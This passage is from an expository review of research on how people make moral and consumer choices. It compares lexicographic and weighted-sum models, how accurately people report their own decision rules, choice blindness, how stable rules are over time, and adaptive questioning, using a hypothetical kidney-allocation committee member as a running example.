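| Computers: which of two ranks higher | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Computers: first choice | 68.6 | 69.2 |

The lexicographic model predicted the first choice of smartphone significantly better, and the weighted sum ordered pairs of computers significantly better. The other two differences were negligible. Yee and colleagues call their description of people "paramorphic," Hoffman's term. A weighted sum with steep enough weights can reproduce any lexicographic order, so its worse predictions of the first choice of smartphone reflect how well each model learned from limited data at least as much as how the students were thinking.

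Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (*Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, 2009) used the same program with 142 people who ranked and rated 18 ski jackets. The weighted sum predicted both the rankings and the ratings better. For pairs that included a jacket that had not been used to fit the models, it was wrong about 16 per cent of the time on rankings and 15 per cent on ratings, compared with 19 and 20 per cent for the lexicographic model. Dieckmann and colleagues had expected experts to be more lexicographic, but the 27 ski instructors in the sample did not differ significantly from the others.

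The lexicographic model still predicted better for a sizeable minority, 50 people when they ranked the jackets and 36 when they rated them. But only 16 people were in both groups, and about 13 would be expected by chance. Dieckmann and colleagues infer that many people change strategy with the task. Alternatively, the difference between the two models may be mostly noise for any one person. Either way, a researcher who labelled Ruth lexicographic after one questionnaire would have little reason to expect the label to hold when she ranks a waiting list.

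### Response times

Two strategies that lead to the same choice may take different amounts of time. Someone using take-the-best should take longer when the patients match on the first cues, because they have to check more cues. Someone who always counts or weighs every cue should take about the same time on every pair.

Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested this in 2007 with data on 415 people from five earlier experiments. Participants had memorized four facts (cues) about each of ten suspects in an invented murder case. They then judged from memory which of two suspects was more likely to be the murderer, a factual question rather than a moral one. Bröder and Gaissmaier sorted people by strategy using their choices alone, then looked at their response times. Each further cue needed added about 1.3 seconds for the 198 take-the-best users, about 0.5 seconds for talliers, and about 0.2 seconds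 for people who used a weighted sum.

The take-the-best users' times depended more on how far down the list they had to go than on how similar the suspects were. Similarity was a possible explanation because pairs that match on the first cues are also more alike, which might make them harder for anyone. In a new experiment, half of the 82 participants learned the facts in an order that differed from their importance. The choices of five of them suggested that they checked the facts in the order they had learned them, and the group's average times followed that order exactly. Five people is a small group, but the way the researchers had classified them did not guarantee this result.

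Rising response times are evidence that people stop early, but not that they use take-the-best, since someone with steep weights can stop at the same cue. Bröder and Gaissmaier similarly note that people who use a weighted sum may not need to retrieve the remaining cues if the two most important ones favour the same suspect.

Glöckner combines choices, decision times and confidence in a single likelihood. Take-the-best predicts more confidence when a more reliable cue decides, and a weighted-sum strategy predicts more confidence when the difference between the options' sums is larger. In his simulations with a 25 per cent error rate, adding times and confidence to the choices raised correct classification from 93 to 96 per cent for take-the-best users, from 79 to 94 for talliers and from 61 to 83 for guessers. The method could also separate strategies that make identical choices, but only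 if the effects on time and confidence were large. When the effects were small, it tended to select the strategy that predicted no difference in time.

Pachur classified his participants using their choices and response times, and choices alone gave much the same result. The response times were more useful for studying the steps people followed. In his first experiment, people who used compensatory strategies took more than three times as long with eight features as with four, while take-the-best users took about the same time with both. He concludes that people can take in four features almost at a glance but have to work through eight one by one. The comparison for take-the-best is uncertain because only five people used it with four features.

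### Looking at information and using it

If an experimenter hides the cues in boxes, the order in which people open them can help show which strategy they are using. Someone using take-the-best compares both patients on one cue before going on to the next, while someone tallying would normally go through one patient's cues and then the other's. But people may not use everything they look at, and Ruth might open every box and still decide by dependents alone.

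People's choices can also mislead about what they ignore. Pachur cites several studies in which people chose as take-the-best predicts, but the cues after the deciding one still affected their response times and confidence. They had apparently taken in cues that take-the-best ignores. On a strict definition they were not using take-the-best, although their choices alone would not have shown this.

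Making people open boxes to see the facts can also change their decisions. Glöckner warns that it makes them take in the facts one at a time, which prevents quick comparisons and overall impressions. Someone who would normally weigh four facts at a glance may use a shortcut because opening boxes is tedious. He recommends less intrusive methods such as eye-tracking.

Response times are easier to collect, and the kidney studies already include them. Cousins and colleagues used them to predict choices, but the times could also help test for early stopping. In Study One each feature had three levels, so two random patients match on any given feature about a third of the time. For a participant with 383 choices, the most important feature could not have decided roughly 128 of them. A participant who stops at the first difference should be slower on those choices than on the rest.

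## How accurate people's accounts of their own choices are

A researcher could also ask Ruth how she decides. She might say that she goes by dependents and looks at waiting time only when patients tie. That rule is take-the-best, and her choices alone could never distinguish it from a weighted sum with steep weights. But her answer helps only if she knows her own rule, and psychologists have argued for half a century about how often people do.

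### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against believing such answers. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. (Some may just have wanted to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit.)

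Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, which an outsider could do equally well, rather than by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed what the effects would be.

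For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The observers were no more or less accurate, and their guesses closely resembled the participants' reports for all four qualities. However, each correlation rests on only five facts and on group averages, so it can't show whether any one woman was right about herself. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

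Their theory predicts that people will be right about an influence when it is noticeable and a plausible cause of the choice. Dependents and waiting time are both, so the theory predicts that Ruth will be right about their influence on her choices. She might not know that she favours the patient on the right of the screen, but a researcher can deal with that by randomizing which side each patient appears on.

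The theory is more of a problem for Gigerenzer's general heuristics, such as copying one's peers or accepting a default, because Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook influences that come from the setting. Their moral example comes from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Latané and Darley asked their participants about this in every way they could think of, and the participants kept denying that the other witnesses had affected them. Similarly, if Ruth copies the majority of her committee, she may sincerely say that she voted as she did because of the patient's children.

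### Judgments that people can't justify

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues looked for judgments that people would keep even after running out of reasons. In 2000 they interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 per cent of the students said this was OK. The interviewer then argued against the others' reasons, mainly by pointing out that no one was harmed, and by the end 32 per cent said it was OK. Many of the rest said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

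Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but the interview had ruled them out. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences. They then ran a similar interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved and did not change their minds. Of those 21, 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, yet all 21 said they couldn't believe it would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most of those who could explain it said they had felt pressed to answer as if harm were impossible.

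In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted students as dumbfounded only if they believed the act was harmless, thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone, and continued to disapprove of the act. One student out of 53 met these criteria. This may understate how common dumbfounding is, because only 14 of the 53 held both beliefs and so could have qualified. Four of the 14 disapproved at first, and two of those four revised one of their views after an interviewer pointed out the conflict. These numbers are too small to establish how common dumbfounding is. Royzman and colleagues also accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong, so a student who sincerely cites harm may not have reached the judgment for that reason.

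Someone modelling Ruth needs to know whether she can tell that dependents made the difference in her choice, not whether she can prove that dependents ought to matter. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated these two questions. They had 332 people rate harmful acts and omissions online, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in one respect. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, because the man's body will slow it and save five people. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track.

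The ratings followed three principles, with statistically significant differences in 17 of the 18 pairs. Cushman and colleagues then showed people pairs they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to explain why their ratings differed. The table gives the percentage of the 526 explanations that fell into each of three categories. An explanation was adequate if it named a real difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings.

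| Principle | Adequate | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm by acting is worse than by failing to act | 81 | 5 | 2 |
| Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60 | 4 | 13 |
| Harm as a means to a goal is worse than harm as a side effect | 32 | 22 | 17 |

People could usually name the first principle but usually not the third. Some recognized the physical contact principle and then rejected it, including one person who felt "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man.

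Some of those who denied a difference may have been right about their own judgments. In four of the six pairs that tested the third principle, the average ratings differed by 0.3 points or less, so some people had probably rated the two scenarios differently by chance. But the gap between the principles remained when Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of these differences. An adequate explanation is weaker evidence than a failed one, because people could have worked it out when they saw the scenarios side by side.

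Cushman and Young (2011) later found that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect how people think about events with no moral content. People may therefore apply the third principle while working out what happened, before they judge it morally, which could be why they find it hard to state. In the kidney experiments, every feature has a label, so Ruth can point to the ones she used, but the people who read about Evan and Dennis were given no labels for means and side effects. The researchers found the influence of this distinction in the ratings only because they had already thought of it and written pairs of stories to test it.

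### Defending the opposite answer

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was widely cited but no research programme continued its experiments. They were developing a programme that compares a person's explanation with that person's own answer. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the photograph they were handed. In 3 of 15 choices, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph of the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

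Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and half rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to their original ratings. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three answers, including two for which the statement had been reversed.

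Participants corrected fewer than half of these reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants missed fewer reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed almost a third when they had marked 1 or 9.

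These participants had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in, and the experimenter restated each reversed answer before asking about it. Even so, their arguments show that a fluent, sensible explanation is poor evidence of what produced an answer. The experiment doesn't measure how often people wrongly explain answers that nobody has altered.

It should also worry researchers who distrust explanations and rely on choices. If people will defend either side of an issue within a few minutes, a single mark on a form is weak evidence of what they think. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to like a rejected option more after someone has passed it off as their choice. If a researcher recorded one of Ruth's choices wrongly and asked her about it, she might give a convincing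 reason for the recorded choice and later choose in line with it.

### Homes, films and fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked 1,144 Americans how they had combined several cues over a long series of choices, which none of the experiments above did. In the first three of their five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine cues, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants knew they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask them about it. The home choices were hypothetical, but people in the film study later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

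Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each cue and whether they had used each of three shortcuts:

- deciding by a single cue
- giving every cue they considered the same weight
- noting only which option was better on a cue, and ignoring by how much

Someone who uses the second and third shortcuts together is tallying. The possible combinations of shortcuts give six methods, including the full weighted sum, which uses no shortcuts. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights and method with the person's report.

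| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one cue | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The reports of weights were very accurate, especially for homes. About half the people choosing homes used a single cue, so naming that cue was enough for a perfect correlation. But the averages fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out.

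People reported their method less accurately. They were right two or three times as often as the one time in six expected from guessing, but most still got at least one shortcut wrong. Those who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. These results are less encouraging for a researcher who wants to know whether Ruth stops early.

In the last two studies, 421 observers each saw all the choices of one earlier participant and earned more money the better they described that person's weights and method. Their reports of the weights correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own correlations. The choosers were also more likely to name the right method than the observers were. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that people show awareness only if they describe themselves better than observers can,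 and Morris and colleagues' participants met that standard.

People might report their weights accurately without observing their own thinking. Someone who knows that she has always hated small homes could report a large weight on size without remembering any of her choices in the experiment. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Either way, someone modelling Ruth can use an accurate report.

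People's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people believed they had, predicted who would be accurate, so Ruth's confidence in her own account is no reason to trust it.

Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Their average prediction for the method was 36 per cent, almost exactly right.

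### Scoring a report against a model

The scientists may have had low expectations partly because older studies had found less self-knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers typically fitted a weighted sum to everyone's choices and compared its weights with the weights people reported. But the full weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of Morris and colleagues' participants. For people who choose in other ways, the older method compared an honest report with the wrong formula.

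Suppose Ruth says that dependents matter most to her, meaning whether a patient has any at all. If nearly every patient in the study has one, two or three, the number of dependents will rarely affect her choices. A weighted sum fitted to those choices will give the number a small weight, and the researcher will conclude that Ruth exaggerates how much she cares about dependents, although she described her rule correctly. The older results were also better than their reputation. Nisbett and Wilson noted that almost all the studies of clinicians and stockbrokers found some agreement between reported and fitted weights, and they attributed this agreement to professional training in what should count.

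Morris and colleagues allowed for more strategies, but they still judged a report by whether it agreed with a model fitted to choices. That is circular if the purpose of asking is to learn what choices can't show. None of their six methods includes a threshold, so Morris and colleagues would also misjudge Ruth's "none or any". They also assume that a person uses the same method throughout. They argue that such errors add noise, so people probably know themselves better than the figures suggest. That is reasonable for the weights but less certain for the steps, because the report of someone who stops early but claims to add everything up could agree perfectly with the fitted model if a weighted sum happens to predict the same choices.

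The results are informative despite the circularity. The observers saw the same choices that the researchers used to fit the model, but their descriptions matched the model less closely than the choosers' did. The choosers must have known something about their preferences that was hard to infer from the choices, and that the model also reflected.

The design also provides little evidence about take-the-best as a sequence of steps. In the home studies, the two options always differed substantially on every cue, so someone using take-the-best would have stopped at the first cue each time, just like someone who only ever considers one. Participants could therefore show that they knew their first cue, but not that they knew which cue they would turn to next. A researcher would most like to hear from Ruth which cue she turns to next when patients match on dependents.

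Checking people's accounts against a fitted model also requires enough choices to fit the model accurately. Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine cues. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the same cue that ranked first in the order inferred from their choices, barely more than the 11 per cent expected from guessing. Farber concludes that people had limited insight, but 27 choices are few for ranking nine cues, so in many cases the inferred ranking may have been wrong. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed many.

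### From films to patients

In the kidney experiments, as in Morris and colleagues' task, people repeatedly compare two options on a short list of labelled features. Ruth's report of how much she cared about each feature in such an experiment might therefore be about as accurate as people's reports about their choices of homes or films. Her report of how she votes in a real committee is harder to trust. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of what influences them when nobody has set the facts out in a table.

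They also expect social choices to raise further problems, because people may not want to know about their biases or admit them. People have little reason to hide that they want a large kitchen, but Ruth may be reluctant to say that she marks patients down for a criminal record. The traffic judge who was much harsher on Arab defendants who stayed away from court would be unlikely to list ethnicity among his reasons. People also have an incentive to overstate their firmness, since others think less of someone who hesitates over a sacred value. These pressures would distort reports of moral choices even if people had perfect insight.

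The results from Cushman and colleagues suggest that no single figure will describe how well people know their own moral rules. In one experiment, the same people adequately explained their judgments 81 per cent of the time for one principle and 32 per cent for another. Ruth could be right that waiting time matters to her but not know that she judges harm used as a means to a goal more harshly than harm that is a side effect.

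### Using an incomplete account

Researchers can learn which cues to record even from a partial account. However much data they collect on four features, they can't learn from it that Ruth cares about a fifth. In the kidney interviews, participants mentioned considerations that a researcher could easily leave out of a table of features, such as the years a patient had already spent on dialysis.

An account can also shorten the list of rules to consider. With four cues, there are 65 possible lexicographic rules if Ruth may ignore some of the cues. If she says only that dependents come first, 16 remain. If she adds that she never considers criminal records, 5 remain.

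Ruth might be wrong, so deleting the other 60 would be a mistake. It is safer to treat what she says as evidence, which her choices can outweigh. Suppose she uses all four cues, which gives 24 possible orders, and people name their first cue correctly 80 per cent of the time. If Ruth names dependents, the 6 orders that begin with dependents share a probability of 80 per cent and the other 18 share 20 per cent, so each of the 6 is 12 times as likely as each of the 18.

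Now she twice chooses a patient who has only a long wait over one who has only dependents. If she errs in one choice out of ten, these choices are 81 times as likely if her order begins with waiting time as if it begins with dependents. The odds are now almost 7 to 1 in favour of the order that contradicts her report. Two clear choices are enough to outweigh a fairly reliable report, so a researcher risks little by asking people to report their order.

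A researcher can't use Ruth's choices to correct what she says about things they don't reveal, such as a wish for equal shares between districts or the point at which she stops looking. Suppose the researcher thinks Ruth is equally likely to use take-the-best or to add up steep weights, and Ruth says that she stops at dependents. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who didn't. If the same is true of Ruth, her statement raises the probability of take-the-best from 50 to about 67 per cent. Asking her to choose between more pairs of patients wouldn't change this, unless the researcher also timed her answers or watched what she looked at.

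## What happens when the rule changes with time or setting

A model of Ruth can be right when a researcher fits it and wrong a month later. She may have changed her mind, she may be in more of a hurry, or the hospital may have started to see a different kind of patient.

### The same pair on different days

In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, every session included the same six pairs of patients. The researchers shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the features to make the pairs harder to recognize. For each pair, they calculated how often each participant chose the patient they picked more often overall. They analysed the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who had answered at least 300 questions.

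Participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on pairs where nearly all of them agreed with each other. They did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three pairs that divided the participants in Study Two. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time has about a 24 per cent chance of giving different answers on two random occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any repeated pair.

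Careless clicking doesn't explain this well. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. Reversals were most common when a weighted sum fitted to the person's choices gave the two patients similar scores. The number of differences between the patients mattered little. People answered one pair the same way 99 per cent of the time, even though the patients differed on all five features.

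In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study with eight features per patient. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. These figures cover the 404 of the 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

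### Slips, mixtures and lasting changes

Ruth could reverse an answer for three reasons. She might follow the same rule as before but make a mistake applying it. She might alternate between rules. Or she might have made a lasting switch from one rule to another.

Suppose she compares C and D once in each of ten sessions, and picks C seven times and D three times. Take-the-best favours C, tallying favours D, and both favour A over B. The table shows what else each explanation predicts. The last column assumes that every session includes a second pair on which the two rules disagree.

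| Explanation | A against B | Order of her answers on C and D | Answers to both conflicting pairs fit the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, with slips in 30% of choices | A 70% of the time | random | in 58% of sessions |
| Take-the-best in a random 70% of sessions, tallying in the rest | always A | random | always |
| Take-the-best at first, tallying from the eighth session | always A | C seven times, then D three times | always |

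The order of the answers is informative even when there are only ten. If every answer has the same chance of being C, all 120 orderings of seven Cs and three Ds are equally likely, so the three Ds would come last only once in 120 times. An average such as "70 per cent stable" leaves out the order.

Real slips are harder to recognize than those in the table. If Ruth slips mainly on close calls, she may always choose A over B and still waver over C and D, as she would with a mixture. The last column can then distinguish slips from a mixture, but only if she keeps to one rule for a whole session. If she picks a rule separately for each question, her answers may look just like slips.

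Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people had changed their rules by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74 per cent for models of two different people. But 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely, so the researchers also had a program answer the same questions by applying a fixed lexicographic rule without error. The models fitted to its sessions agreed on only about 88 per cent of pairs. More than half of the apparent change in people would therefore appear even if nobody had changed their rule.

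Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap, about seven points in Study One and nine in Study Two, as evidence that people change how they decide. But their program never made mistakes, and participants' mistakes would also make one session's model differ from the next. A fairer comparison would use a program that reversed its answers as often as the participants did.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups, according to how stable their answers to repeated pairs were and how well their session models agreed. The 196 people with relatively stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. This moved them from weighing features towards a one-cue rule, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what they cared about. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated the features. The ratings of those with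 relatively stable answers matched their choices less well than other people's did, apparently because they still rated features as important that hardly affected their choices. This suggests a shortcut rather than a change in values, but the difference between the groups was only just significant.

Another 153 people were unstable on both measures. They used the most features, and the importance of each feature in their fitted models kept shifting. Keswani and colleagues report that this shift grew strongly over the sessions. But their measure sums the squared changes between sessions, so it can only grow, and noise alone would produce the same trend.

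The predictions are better evidence. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model, which used a neural network to score the patients, on 80 per cent of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's choices together, but this model made more errors in every group.

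Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the model made more errors the more questions had passed since training, and this trend was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. Neither slips at a constant rate nor a mixture with constant proportions can explain this, because the model would do equally well a week later. A lasting change in people's rule can explain it, but so can growing tiredness, which would make later answers noisier. Training a model on the last session and testing it on the first would help separate these explanations, because the early answers should be easy to predict if people had only become tired but hard to predict if their rule had changed.

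### Costs, deadlines and feedback

Experiments on factual judgments give clearer evidence of what makes people switch strategies. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review their experiments with a simulated stock market, in which participants paid to uncover facts about companies before guessing which share would do best. When information was expensive, the choices of about 65 per cent of participants fitted take-the-best. Across 11 conditions in which the task was new to participants, more of them used take-the-best when it earned more relative to weighing all the cues (a correlation of 0.83).

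Time pressure has a similar effect. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1999 that people in a hurry looked up less information and were more likely to compare the options one cue at a time. A deadline could therefore make Ruth look like a take-the-best user even if her values hadn't changed. But people don't always save effort when they can. Participants in the stock market often started by buying more information than they needed, and in one experiment 38% of them kept paying for a useless cue.

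Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which strategy to use from how well each one has paid off. (The initials stand for strategy selection learning.) Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out the theory in equations. Each strategy i has an expectancy qᵢ, and the probability of using it is its share of the total:

pᵢ = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N).

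After each choice, the payoff is added to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. The person also makes slips at a constant rate. The theory therefore describes a mixture of strategies whose proportions change with experience.

Suppose someone starts with an expectancy of 15 for weighing the cues and 3 for take-the-best, and each correct answer adds 1 to the expectancy of the strategy used. At first, this person weighs the cues 83 per cent of the time. If take-the-best then succeeds 12 times while weighing gains nothing, both expectancies are 15 and the person is equally likely to use either strategy.

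Rieskamp applied the theory to 24 people who earned 7 pence for each correct answer and paid 1 penny for each of up to six cues. Buying every cue left a profit of at most 1 penny, while guessing would have earned 3.5 pence on average. Even so, people started with a slight preference for weighing, by 59 to 41 per cent according to the fitted theory. Take-the-best became the better predictor of their choices only after they had practised.

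People can also keep using a strategy after it stops working well. In a 2006 experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, some participants made 80 choices in a market that rewarded take-the-best and then 80 in one that rewarded weighing. In Rieskamp's reanalysis, only 27 per cent were classified as weighing the cues in the second half, compared with 70 per cent of people who started in that market. The theory explains this easily, because someone who nearly always uses take-the-best rarely finds out that weighing now works better. When the markets came in the opposite order, 65 per cent ended up using take-the-best. Bröder and Schiffer had found no such switch in their analysis, which included more versions of weighing, so the result depends partly on which strategies the researcher considers.

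It is unclear how much of this applies to Ruth. Nobody pays her for choosing the right patient, so she lacks the feedback that drives learning in this theory, although her colleagues' approval might have a similar effect. Costs and deadlines don't depend on feedback, so they seem more likely to change how she decides.

Bröder and Newell also describe an alternative in which people never switch strategies. Instead, people gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead, and accept a smaller lead when information is expensive. The data Bröder and Newell review can't show whether people do this or switch strategies. Someone who only wants to predict Ruth's choices doesn't need to know which is right, but does need to record whether she was working to a deadline.

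### Changing a third option

The other options can also affect a choice. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) asked 51 students to choose among three rescue plans after a disaster. In one question, the first plan had a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people and the second had a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. The third plan had either a 40 per cent chance of saving 22, which is worse than the first plan, or a 25 per cent chance of saving 33, which is worse than the second. Each student answered both versions.

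Students usually gave the same answer both times. When they switched between the first two plans, 84 per cent of the switches were to whichever plan was clearly better than the third. This pattern disappeared when the third plan was worse than both.

A later experiment with 456 people used a wider range of dilemmas, such as whether to deliver an emergency drug faster at the cost of more pollution. When the third option was worse than one of the others in a single respect, people switched towards the favoured option in 10 per cent of cases, switched the other way in 5 per cent and gave the same answer in 78 per cent. The effect is therefore small. In an earlier experiment with 475 people, it appeared in only some dilemmas, and it reversed when people chose between cheaper boots and better treatment for the workers who made them.

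No rule that gives each option a fixed score can produce this effect. Lexicographic rules can't either, even if they have thresholds. If the third plan is no better than the first in any respect, it can eliminate the second plan only if the first would have eliminated it anyway. Hao and Lewis favour the explanation that people can judge each plan's value only roughly, so they also use the easier comparisons between plans as evidence. A plan that clearly beats another then looks better overall.

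A study that shows only two patients at a time can't detect any of this. If the hospital then used the fitted model to pick from a waiting list of forty, the model would leave out an influence that might affect Ruth's own choice.

### A new population of patients

A model can also fail when Ruth's rule stays the same. Suppose she uses take-the-best without error, and a researcher records 100 of her choices at a hospital where the cues seldom conflict. In 80 pairs, one patient dominates the other. In the other 20, each patient is better on exactly one cue, and these pairs cover every combination of two cues.

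The researcher fits a weighted sum with a support vector machine, a standard method that finds the smallest weights that decide every observed pair by at least one point. If some of the pairs differ only on criminal record, that cue needs a weight of at least 1. Each higher cue's weight must then exceed the one below it by at least 1, so the weights come out as 4, 3, 2 and 1. These weights fit all 100 choices and would also pass a test on new pairs from the same hospital.

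The hospital then starts using the model at a second site, where patients with dependents tend to have joined the waiting list recently and to have less to gain from a transplant. The table shows how many of every 100 pairs are of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Weighted sum picks | Take-the-best picks | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | the better patient | the better patient | 80 | 30 |
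| One cue on each side, such as dependents against a long wait | dependents (4 to 3) | dependents | 20 | 20 |
| Dependents against a long wait and a large gain | the other patient (5 to 4) | dependents | 0 | 30 |
| Dependents against all three other cues | the other patient (6 to 4) | dependents | 0 | 20 |

The weighted sum now predicts only 50 of Ruth's 100 choices, no better than chance. If she made a mistake in one choice out of ten, the weighted sum would predict 90 per cent of her choices at the first hospital and 50 per cent at the second, while take-the-best would predict 90 per cent at both.

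Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would have fitted the choices at the first hospital equally well and predicted every choice at the second, but the method picked the smaller weights by default. The researcher could have anticipated the problem by checking whether the new hospital had kinds of conflict missing from the old data.

Ruth might not keep her rule at the second hospital, though. Following it there would often mean turning down patients who had waited longer and would gain more, so she might start to weigh the cues. A model that correctly recovered take-the-best from her old choices would then fail too. The researcher would need new choices from the second hospital, especially on pairs like those in the last two rows.

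### Choosing questions adaptively

A program can find such pairs by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In a common method, called active learning, the program picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain.

This method would work well for Ruth if her rule stayed the same. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the program would ask about a tie, such as a patient whose only advantage is having dependents against one with a long wait and no criminal record. Ruth picks the patient with dependents, which raises the weight of dependents to 5. After four such questions, each about a tie under the current weights, the weights reach 8, 4, 2 and 1 and reproduce take-the-best. But the method concentrates on close calls, which people reverse most often.

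Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test what happens when the usual assumptions fail. They compared choosing questions at random with two adaptive methods. The first asked about the pair closest to a tie. The second, which was Bayesian, chose the question whose answer should reveal most about which model was right. They fitted a weighted sum to up to 50 answers from each simulated person.

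Some simulated people changed their weights partway through the test. In one version, they started by weighing every feature and then used only the most important one, like the real participants who relied increasingly on a single feature. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. Both methods were still choosing questions to refine a model of the old preferences.

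The benefit of adaptive questions also depended on the type of noise. The Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning did when the simulated people had fixed weights but made mistakes on close calls, but adaptive questions gave almost no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next, as in a mixture of rules.

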